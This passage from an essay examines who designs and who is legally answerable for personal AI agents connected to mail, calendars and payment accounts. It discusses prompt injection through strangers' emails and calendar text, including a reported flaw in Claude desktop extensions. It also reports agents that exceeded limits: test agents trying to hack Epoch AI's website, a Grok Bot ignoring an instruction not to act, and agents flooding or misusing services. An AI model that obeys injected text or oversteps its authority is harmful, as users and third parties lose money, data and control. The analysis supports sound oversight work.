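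The separate mailbox and the £200 account are probably the best choice for this designer, because the assistant can keep answering clients at night. It could still send a client the wrong price. If that worries her more than a slow reply, she should also have the assistant draft its replies for her to send.

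## Who designed the resulting system?

The freelance designer connected her mail to answer clients faster, her calendar because many replies concern appointments, her customer table to chase unpaid invoices, and her payment account to make refunds. Because clients write at night, she set incoming email to start the assistant automatically. She never considered whether a stranger's email should be able to start an assistant that can make payments. It helps to ask whether she built an agent or only connected some services before asking who designed the result.

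### Are connected services an agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected AI to provide services such as translation or engineering design, each with a bounded task. Together these services could do as much as a general agent without becoming one. He rejected the assumptions, made by many writers on advanced AI, that a very capable AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals and that several capable systems joined together would amount to such an agent. He thought agents would still exist, but as something people choose to build, and called them "not central, they are products" in a 2018 EA Global talk with the same title.

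Drexler's argument starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a single score, called utility. He points out that even a program that does nothing, or acts only once, meets this condition, because it cannot contradict an earlier choice. A translation service can therefore be perfectly rational without pursuing anything beyond translating the text it is given.

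Joining such services doesn't give them a common utility function either. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and some services are useful because they oppose each other, as when one proposes a plan and another criticises it. A person can also consult competing services, which she can't do with a single agent.

The designer's workflow for new enquiries fits Drexler's picture well, because the model only turns an email into a name and a date. Her assistant fits it badly, because one model receives the results from the mail, calendar, table and payment servers and decides what to do next. The servers themselves are separate, and MCP is designed to keep each from seeing into the others. Unless she adds one, she has no competing service to check whether an invoice is genuine.

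Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that coupled services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Four years later, he reviewed his report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems, but language models provided many services with one general technology. General agents might therefore be easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent is more valuable than a set of task-focused ones.

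In the designer's case, agency is probably better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question. In OpenAI's 2023 paper "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues take this approach. They consider a system more agentic the better it can adapt to pursue complex goals in complex surroundings with little direct supervision. Stein similarly distinguishes an agent's tools, which define what it can do, from its configuration, which determines how much it does without further direction. The designer expanded what her assistant could do by connecting the payment account, and she reduced its supervision by turning off approval and adding a trigger, but the model's ability to adapt came from the vendor.

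So she did build an agent, or at least made a chat assistant much more like one. Being an agent is different from having standing authority, the lasting ability to act in her name without her approving each action. Her published workflow has standing authority over new table rows but is hardly an agent. Claude in Manual mode, with its sending tools set to ask, can plan and adapt like an agent but can't send a message until she agrees.

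### Why usefulness favours agents

Three years before Drexler's report, Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not be content with AI that only advises. The essay responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy and AI, to keep advanced AI as a "tool". A tool calculates the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent also carries it out.

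Gwern's economic argument is that "agents are what users want". Travellers, for example, want good directions only as a way to arrive. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If that person accounts for half of the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed.

From the designer's point of view, the person who approves the assistant's work causes nearly all of the delay. Suppose a client writes at 11 p.m., the assistant drafts a reply in one minute, and the user approves it at 8 a.m. The client has waited 540 minutes, 539 of them for the user's approval. A faster model could shorten the wait by a minute at most, while removing the approval step would shorten it by nearly nine hours.

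Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always refrain from acting, but acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when to refrain. An assistant that can send messages without approval is as safe as one limited to drafts only if it never sends a draft by mistake. In the rest of the essay, Gwern argues that AI learns better when it can choose its own data and experiments. This may explain what AI companies build, but it doesn't explain why a freelancer connects her payment account.

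*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a more recent version of the economic argument. Companies try to make AI act like an agent because it makes business sense and their users want it.

Users don't always want an assistant to do as much as it can. Engadget's writer used Muse for a few weeks with OpenTable and Spotify as its only connected accounts outside Meta. She had it make price trackers, a recipe book and a page of her published work, and was fairly impressed. The user who asked OpenAI for faster updates in Notion wanted to permanently allow one kind of change but keep approving deletions. Both people wanted the assistant to act, which fits the pressure Gwern describes, but neither wanted one assistant that could do everything.

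Drexler and Gwern disagree less than they seem to. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, Drexler assumes that somebody will eventually build a general agent, "if only for the lulz". Gwern claims that many people will have better reasons. Both describe people who want an agent, whereas the designer wanted several errands done. Gwern's argument explains why she removed each obstacle as she met it, and Drexler's shows that she had an alternative, such as two unconnected assistants. Neither argument depends on her having thought about the authority of the whole system.

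### Built on purpose, as a by-product or by accident

Some people build the whole system deliberately. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes using Claude Code to make "a ridiculously ambitious set of productivity tools" for the writer's personal use. One part of the project involves deep connections to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp, Signal, Notion and Google Drive, among others. Someone who lists the services in advance and writes software to join them intends the combination, even if some of its effects are a surprise.

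In the designer's case, the risk of strangers' emails leading to payments is better described as a foreseeable by-product. She didn't intend it, but she could have worked it out from four facts she knew, although no screen showed them together: anyone could email her, each email would start the assistant, the assistant could make payments, and she had told it not to ask first.

The assistant's authority was accidental if it depended on something the user wasn't told or that changed later. She could not have foreseen that a file-storage company would add a deletion tool after she connected her account, and a subscriber who connected Gmail to Claude in August could hardly have expected the later switch to Auto mode.

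These descriptions always depend on whose knowledge is considered. To the subscriber, the new authority was an accident, but Anthropic had chosen and announced the new default. The storage company also added its deletion tool on purpose, and could have foreseen that some users would already have allowed every action. Deciding who designed a setup therefore requires finding out who made each decision behind it.

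### Who made the decisions

The table does this for the freelance designer's assistant.

| Decision | Who made it | Could she have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the model interprets an unclear email and picks its next tool | The vendor, by training or choosing the model | Only through instructions, which the model may not follow |
| Which actions a connector offers, and how it describes them to the model | The connector's maker | She can turn off some tools but usually can't rewrite them |
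| How narrow an access grant can be | Google and the other account services | No |
| Whether the assistant asks before acting, if she changes nothing | The vendor | Yes, and she turned the requests off |
| Which accounts share one assistant | The designer | Yes |
| That each new email starts the assistant | The designer, with a feature the vendor built | Yes |
| What the emails contain | Anyone who has her address | No |

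The table has no row for whether a stranger's email may lead to a payment, because nobody decided that and the answer follows from five or six other decisions.

Connector makers have more influence than their place in the table suggests. Google describes its own Workspace servers as letting AI agents create draft emails, upload files and schedule meetings. If a mail server can create drafts but not send them, users have to send every email themselves, whatever permissions they have chosen in the assistant. The maker of a server that can send email also writes the description that helps the model decide when to use that function.

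Those makers range from AI companies and banks to volunteers. Stein found signs that developers had used AI to create 62 per cent of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. A model may therefore have written the description that another model later uses to choose a tool, though a human developer still published it.

Other setups would have different names in the middle column. SpaceXAI turned on the "proactive" feature of Grok Bot by default, so a user who never chose a trigger could still have one. In managed versions of Claude's desktop app, Anthropic lets an administrator install connectors that employees can't remove, so the employer chooses some of the connections on every device.

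### The user who combined the parts

If designing a system means choosing its parts and putting them together for a purpose, the designer designed this one. She selected the accounts, connected them to one assistant and decided when it should run.

Research on end-user programming supports that description. "The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering", a 2011 survey by Amy Ko and colleagues, defines such programming as writing a program mainly for one's own use, as a teacher does when she makes a spreadsheet to calculate grades. She needn't think of herself as a programmer, and the spreadsheet is hers even if she has never heard of software testing.

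The survey also contrasts professional programmers, who tend to write down what a program must do and test it cautiously, with end users, who usually keep the requirements in their heads and are overconfident that the result works. The designer set up her assistant much as people design spreadsheets. She never wrote down what it must not do, and she probably tried it on a few friendly emails.

Researchers in that field responded mainly by improving the tools. One method colours the border of each spreadsheet cell to show how well the user has tested its formula. A setup screen could similarly mark "new email can lead to a payment" as something the system's owner has never considered. Toolmakers can reduce mistakes that people predictably make, which is a reason to doubt that the user alone is at fault.

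Once it is running, the assistant is less predictable than a spreadsheet. A formula gives the same result whenever its inputs are the same, so a teacher can learn from testing it. The designer's assistant may treat two similar emails differently. She chose its parts, but she has less control over what they do together than the teacher has over a spreadsheet.

Anthropic has publicly relied on the user's choices in a dispute of this kind. In February 2026, the security vendor LayerX reported a risk in how Claude could combine separately installed desktop extensions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic replied that the problem "falls outside our current threat model" and that users "explicitly configure and grant permissions to MCP servers they choose to run locally". A spokesperson added that an affected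 user must have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised the same caution as with any third-party software.

Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX, objected that AI companies "don't see themselves responsible" for their users' security. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who is responsible for each layer. He also pointed out, in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, that the AI model determines which installed connectors to use and how to chain them.

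Both sides described real decisions. The user installed the tools and turned off the prompts, and the model chose how to combine the tools. The two sides disagreed over whether a user who agrees to connect her calendar, and separately agrees to install a more powerful tool, has also agreed to let text from the calendar direct that tool. Anthropic assumed in its reply that she has. But the two agreements don't imply this, because she may have installed the powerful tool only to carry out her own requests.

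Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is also incomplete, since Anthropic distributed the extensions through its own marketplace. Its position is stronger if it means only that a company can't test every combination its users might create. Anthropic has accepted responsibility for individual parts. Researchers at Koi Security reported faults in three of Anthropic's own connectors through its reporting programme, and the faults were rated high severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

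The spokesperson's point about prompts has weakened since February. Where Claude now starts in Auto mode, Anthropic, not the user, turned the prompts off. The point still applies to the designer, who turned them off herself.

### The vendor, and the owner of the dog

A better candidate may be the company that runs the assistant. It chose or trained the model, set the defaults, built the trigger feature and holds a record of every connection. It can also change overnight how all its users' setups behave. If the designer of a system is whoever is best placed to foresee and change how its parts work together, there is a good case for naming the company.

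Jason Aten argued along these lines in his dispute with Meta over Muse's access to his messages. In the column that Engadget quotes, he said the system's design was at fault even if he had unknowingly turned on the access. On that view, when a user clicks a button without understanding what it does, whoever designed the button has partly made the decision.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, compares an AI agent to a dog. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that if a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible and can't say that the dog "went rogue". In his comparison, the owner is the company that releases the agent. He accuses such companies of deploying autonomous AI and then avoiding responsibility for the harm it causes.

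The companies describe ownership differently. Meta tells users on its security page, "You stay in control of your Muse and decide the access it gets." Engadget notes that both Meta and OpenAI encourage people to treat their agents as digital pets, with their own names and looks. That description implies that the agent belongs to the user.

A dog's owner normally knows the animal, benefits from keeping it and holds the lead. With an AI agent, knowledge, benefit and control are split among several parties. The freelance designer benefits from her assistant and decides which accounts it can access. The vendor runs it on its own computers, knows far more about how it behaves and can retrain it without asking her. The NewCore employee who told a Grok Bot not to act on its own, without effect, plainly did not control it; SpaceXAI did. The designer herself gave up control over payments when she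 let her assistant make them without asking.

The owner can also be a third party, neither the model's maker nor an ordinary user, as a case from October 2026 shows. The testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task, often with the instruction "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". Some had internet access, and they tried to hack the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Google made the model, but Trajectory Labs chose the task and the wording and gave some agents internet access. Counting only the company that releases a model as the owner leaves the people who made those choices out of the comparison.

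OpenAI's 2023 paper defines three roles that help answer this question. A model developer makes the model. A system deployer builds and operates the larger system around it, including the connections between the model's output and tools. A user starts an instance of that system and gives it a goal. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. But when the freelance designer adds a payment server and a trigger, she does some of the deployer's work while still being the user.

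Shavit and colleagues expected one party to hold several roles. In her print shop's setup, she and the vendor share the single role of deployer, and each lacks knowledge it requires. The vendor knows how its software passes results to the model but nothing about the shop's invoices. She can recognise a strange invoice but doesn't know how the model will treat it. Shavit and colleagues say at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but the roles don't determine whether that should be her or the vendor.

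The vendor designed the defaults and the trigger feature, and decided what warnings to give, if any. It didn't decide to combine this mailbox with this payment account. The vendor designed the whole setup only if offering a combination to millions of people is the same as choosing it for each of them.

### The makers of the connectors

It is harder to argue that the connector makers designed the whole system. They know that users will combine their products with others, since that is the purpose of MCP. But the maker of the mail server can't see that a user has also connected a payment server, or that every email triggers a run.

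Providers are more plausibly responsible for powers that a tool's advertised job doesn't require. If a payment provider offers a tool called "refund customer" that can pay any bank account, it makes a dangerous combination much easier to create. The provider can foresee that an assistant with this tool will sometimes read text from strangers, even if it doesn't know about the designer's mailbox. It could limit refunds to people who have already paid the designer.

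A tool's maker bears a larger share of the responsibility when it changes the tool after a user has connected it, because it is altering an existing setup and may be the only party that knows about the change. It is responsible for the changed tool, but not for everything else attached to the assistant.

A large company can warn its customers and keep supporting old versions, but a volunteer who posts a free server for his own calendar may not know that anyone else uses it. Treating him as the designer of every setup that includes his server would discourage people from publishing their work and do little for a user whose assistant has sent the wrong invitation.

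### Several people, or nobody

Nobody planned the freelancer's whole setup in advance, so in that sense nobody designed it. But people can still be responsible for a result they didn't plan if they could have foreseen and prevented it.

In the case of the false invoice, the designer could have made payments require her approval. The vendor could have warned her when she created the trigger, and the payment provider could have asked her about payees she had never paid before. All three bear some responsibility, because each could foresee the danger at least in general terms and had an easy way to reduce it. The designer knew the most about this setup, while either company could have protected many more people with a single change.

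*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026), an untested proposal for managing agents in companies, argues that power moves to whoever controls an agent's objective and permission boundaries. The freelancer and her vendor share control of both. She writes the instructions, but the vendor decides which model interprets them. She chooses the permissions from a menu the vendor wrote.

When responsibility is divided, each party can blame another. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame tends to fall on the human nearest to a failure, even though that person had limited control over the automated system, while the system's reputation stays intact. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when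 the autopilot disconnected.

Something like this happened to Matt Robb. People accepted his click on "allow always" as the explanation, although Muse had written the reply containing his address and Meta had decided that one click could approve that reply for every future buyer.

The comparison shouldn't excuse users altogether. Airline pilots don't choose how their autopilot works or which instruments feed it, whereas the designer chose her connections and can remove them in a few minutes. However, she usually has less chance than a pilot to intervene once the system is running. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for connecting the payment account to an assistant that reads strangers' mail, but less reasonable to blame her for failing to predict exactly how the model would treat a particular message.

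The best answer, then, is that several people designed the freelancer's setup, each through the decisions they made. This assumes that she chose the connections herself, which users often don't do.

### A copied template

Suppose the designer finds a workflow called "Pay my bills by email" on an automation platform. She copies it, signs in to her own accounts and publishes it. Someone else chose the trigger and the steps and decided not to require approval, so in this case she is not the person who combined the parts.

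In this case one person, the template's author, did design the whole system. But he may have written it for a private mailbox that only one supplier knew about. It was safe there but becomes dangerous in a mailbox whose address is on a public website. In Ko and colleagues' terms, he wrote a program for his own use and then released it to people with different needs. He should state what kind of mailbox the template is meant for, and the platform that lists it is in a good position to require this.

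A designer who uses a template is still responsible for where she uses it. If every step is fixed, the diagram shows her that incoming mail leads to a payment. If the template contains an agent step, in which a model picks from a list of tools, the diagram shows her much less, and more of the responsibility stays with the template's author. The makers of the mail and payment connectors have done nothing different from before, which is another sign that they did not design the whole system.

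### A setup the assistant made

In January, Exponential View (2026), a technology newsletter, described a case where the assistant did some of the designing. Its writer had just installed Clawdbot, an earlier name for the personal agent OpenClaw, and asked it to connect to his studio lights and security cameras. Clawdbot found the addresses software could use to control them and wrote its own skill for doing so, which let him switch the lights from WhatsApp.

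He chose the goal and the devices, so the result was deliberate even though, like someone who commissions a piece of work, he didn't build the connection himself. If the skill had also left the cameras open to other people, he would not have intended that, and he would have been unlikely to notice it without reading the code.

The user's share of the design is smaller if the assistant also proposes the goal. Suppose the designer complains about bookkeeping, and her assistant offers to connect her payment account and check each new email for invoices. If she replies "Yes, please", she has agreed to the whole combination, which she never did when she connected the accounts one by one. But she is relying on the assistant's description of what the combination can do, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly followed their agent's recommendation.

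The assistant designed this setup in the ordinary sense of the word, since it chose the parts and worked out how to join them. But it can't refund her money or decide to offer better warnings next time. Most of that responsibility falls to the vendor, which gave its product the ability to propose and build such setups. The vendor can't reply, as Anthropic did in February, that the user configured everything herself. The vendor could have the assistant list the risks alongside the benefits, and leave the payment tool set to ask for approval until she changes it in the settings.

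### A setup whose builder has left

A three-person studio has a workflow that reads a shared mailbox every night and sends reminders to clients who haven't paid. The employee who built it left in the spring. In October the workflow sends a threatening letter to a client who paid months ago, and neither remaining partner knows it exists.

The former employee chose the parts, but she can no longer repair or stop the workflow, which sends the letter under the studio's name regardless of whose credentials it uses. Closing her account might have ended the workflow if it ran on her personal credentials, but if it uses the studio's key, it will keep running until somebody revokes that key.

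Someone still seems responsible for the workflow after its designer has gone. The dog comparison works better here than it did for new products. Someone who takes over a house and keeps the dog that came with it becomes responsible for the dog, even though she didn't breed or train it. Likewise, the partners become responsible for the workflow once they know about it and leave it on. Before that, their failure was not keeping track of what ran in the studio's name.

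The former employee also bears some responsibility. If she knew that the workflow depended on her correcting the list of unpaid invoices by hand, she should have told her colleagues before she left. The platform could help by alerting the studio when the person who published an active workflow no longer has an account there. But someone at the studio would have to receive the alert and decide whether to keep the workflow, so the studio would still need to make a current employee responsible for it.

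## Who is answerable in contract and in law?

A client whose rates reach a competitor will want to know who broke a promise to him or was careless with his information, and probably won't care who designed the freelancer's setup. Courts have decided very few cases about AI assistants, so most of the answers come from older rules on contracts, payments and personal data, which differ from country to country. Suppose the freelancer works in England and has clients in France and California.

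### What the vendors' terms offer

Anthropic's consumer terms, as they stood in 2025, made users responsible for the actions Claude took for them and warned that these might contain errors or not work as intended. They limited Anthropic's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous six months. OpenAI's general terms used the same formula but counted twelve months of payments. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, however large her losses.

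Consumer law restricts such limits in Europe, and OpenAI has separate terms for users there. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't contract out of that duty. But the Act only protects people acting mainly outside their trade, and the designer uses her assistant to answer clients, so she would have to rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. That Act lets a court reject an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but it doesn't cover every contract with a foreign company.

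Someone who runs the automation platform n8n on her own computer has even less recourse, because its licence excludes all liability for damages as far as the law allows. That exclusion is easier to defend than a similar clause in a paid service, since the company neither runs her copy nor charges for it.

The caps don't bind the designer's clients, who never agreed to them. If a leaked price list costs a client £5,000, the client can claim the full amount from the designer, who may recover only a couple of hundred dollars from the vendor.

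### What the EU's AI Act would call her

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activities. Article 2(10) confirms that individuals have no deployer's duties when their use is purely personal.

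A man in Paris who had an agent clear out his private inbox would therefore have no duties under the Act, but a freelancer there who uses an agent to answer clients is a deployer. Working in England doesn't necessarily exempt the designer, because the Act also covers deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, and her assistant writes to a client in France.

She might even be a provider. Under Article 3, supplying a system "for own use" can count as putting it into service, so building it only for herself wouldn't exclude her. She could argue that the vendor developed the system and she only configured it. A regulator could answer that she connected a model to four accounts and a trigger, and that the result writes to people in her name. The Act as adopted doesn't define an AI agent or specify how much configuration amounts to development.

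The answer makes little difference to the designer, because the Act does not class answering mail or chasing invoices as high-risk uses. Under Article 50, a provider's main duty for such a system is to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A client who gets a reply under the designer's name may not realise that AI wrote it.

In theory, a five-person firm could take on duties meant for a manufacturer by typing one sentence into a chat, telling its assistant to rank the job applications in a shared mailbox. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use, and anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider under Article 25. Once the provider's duties apply, the firm's would include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

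The firm could reply that it used a general-purpose product without changing it. The vendor's documents would then matter, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by its provider's instructions and marketing. A firm that ranks applicants with a product whose vendor prohibits that use is in a weaker position than one whose vendor advertises it.

Neither role determines who pays for a mistake, because the Act gives injured people no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. No special framework exists, but ordinary contract and negligence law still applies.

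### When the assistant is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. Software counts as a product, including cloud software. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a server for his own calendar would usually be exempt.

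Under Article 7(2), a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court must also consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after it goes on sale. A vendor couldn't defend itself simply by saying that it hadn't tested the combination that caused the danger. Any maker of a personal agent can foresee that people will connect it to both email and payments.

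But the directive wouldn't help with a false invoice or a leaked price list. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Under its recitals, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy should not by themselves lead to liability. A family whose assistant wiped its photo archive would have the clearest claim. The designer couldn't claim for wiped client files because she uses them professionally, and the directive doesn't bind the UK anyway.

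### The user's tool

The United States had rules about "electronic agents" long before chat assistants. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines these as programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew what they were doing. According to the drafters' official comments, whoever employs a tool is generally "responsible for the results obtained by the use of that tool".

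Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo some mistakes she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the shop's software gave her no chance to correct it, provided she tells the shop promptly and hasn't used the goods. The section doesn't cover the kind of error that Annica Benning blamed on her Instinct agent when it bought a swimsuit with store credit, because her own agent made the alleged mistake. A shop could also argue that its checkout page gave a chance to correct the order, even if only software saw that page.

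The Act leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake, which usually depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant program. That approach suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to an assistant, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to buy the swimsuit. A consumer in England or the EU would have a simpler remedy, because she can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

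Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the vendor and the freelancer. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of it was someone else's fault, and they would mostly argue about those questions.

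*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that such an excuse is unlikely to achieve much elsewhere. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted another page of its website. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy, and awarded him C$812.02 including interest and fees.

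The tribunal decided that a firm is responsible to its customers for what its chatbot tells them. It didn't consider whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but an English judge would probably be as unsympathetic to a designer who blamed her AI assistant.

A vendor can sometimes also be answerable. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. They also argue that publicised incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make similar harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict exactly how it would happen. That argument counts against both a vendor that sets defaults for millions of people and a freelancer who has read about the incidents and still lets her assistant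 pay without asking.

### Payments with access the user handed over

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers from unauthorised electronic transfers. If a consumer gives someone the means of access to her account, the regulation does not treat that person's transfers as unauthorised until she tells her bank that the person is no longer authorised. According to the official commentary, she is liable even if the person goes beyond what she allowed.

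That exclusion fits a relative who borrows a bank card and takes out too much. A user might store her bank login with an agent that then makes a payment she never wanted. If a court treated the agent's vendor as the person with the card, she would bear the loss. If the court treated the agent as her tool, the payment would come from her and wouldn't be unauthorised, so she could easily bear the loss then too.

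The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation E, said in 2021 that a consumer who is tricked into giving a thief a login does not count as having handed it over under the regulation. It has not said the same about a thief who tricks the consumer's assistant into making the payment. Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal or household purposes, so it does not cover a freelancer's business account.

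The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 give very small businesses much the same protection as consumers. A provider must refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer usually bears no more than £35. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep her security details safe. A payment is authorised only if she consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form she agreed with the provider. It is unclear whether telling an assistant to pay invoices as they arrive counts as consent to such a series.

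Since October 2024, UK providers have also had to reimburse many customers who authorised a bank transfer because a fraudster deceived them. The limit is £85,000, and the provider can deduct up to £100. Very small businesses qualify, but customers who were grossly negligent may not.

A bank may object to the assistant before any payment goes wrong. UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from accounts for security reasons. If a customer gives an agent her login against her bank's rules, the bank can more easily argue that she was negligent.

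### When the service refuses

Resy does not allow unapproved bots or agents and has locked out users whose agents kept checking for tables, Hindustan Times reports. One user sent a single text message to his Instinct agent, which flooded Resy with requests, and Resy closed his account. It later reinstated the account, according to *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* by Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection.

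Amazon also cited its customers' agreement to its terms when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the agent, and Meta declined, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Shoppers then saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Todd Bishop (2026) first reported the block, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

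Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that all three complaints concern Meta, but the contract binds the shopper. Meta had also told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". That sentence comes from an explanation of advertising data and doesn't allocate liability, but it describes what Amazon's computers record.

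Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon argued that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, because Amazon had refused permission.

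In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a central question was whether the user's consent was enough for Perplexity's AI assistant to access Amazon's computers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A district judge sided with Amazon and granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on August 4. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

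Smith also noted that the Act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts should read its ambiguities narrowly. Amazon's reading could have exposed shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically correct.

The ruling does not establish a right to use any agent anywhere. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, such as negligence claims, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision may give AI developers some protection. Users gain less from it, because if they are the ones accessing Amazon's store, they are also the ones breaking its rules by using an agent.

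It is also uncertain whether the reasoning extends to personal agents that run in the cloud. Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, so a computer that Meta provides does contact Amazon's servers. A court might still see Muse as a tool that the shopper operates remotely. Or it could follow the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Mondaq's summary, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their logins with that company. The court distinguished that case in August but didn't overrule it.

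In the Perplexity dispute, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by December 1 a judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

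For now, a user's permission can defeat a hacking claim, at least when the assistant works in a browser on her own computer, but the service can still enforce its contract with her. United Airlines amended its conditions on November 11 to ban unauthorised personal agents from booking its flights, including through travel agencies, and to let it cancel such bookings without notice, according to Colhoun in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*. A traveller could lose her seat even if she gave her agent permission and paid the fare.

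United's reasons include unintended purchases and the loss of frequent-flyer miles. It also objects to software making safety declarations at check-in, where passengers must confirm that their bags contain nothing banned. Services also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Amazon made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and agents don't look at adverts. According to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*, JetBlue's president said of United's ban that airlines were partly worried that AI intermediaries might eventually ask to be paid for bookings. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify have instead agreed to let Muse make purchases.

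Even a service that doesn't object to an agent can mistake it for an attack. On October 17, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, an anti-Trump protest group, for about 90 minutes during nationwide demonstrations. A Claude tool had been reading profiles and posts at roughly four times the normal rate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. Meta apologised and called the suspension an error. The tool only read data, so requiring approval for write actions would not have prevented the suspension.

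### People whose messages the assistant reads

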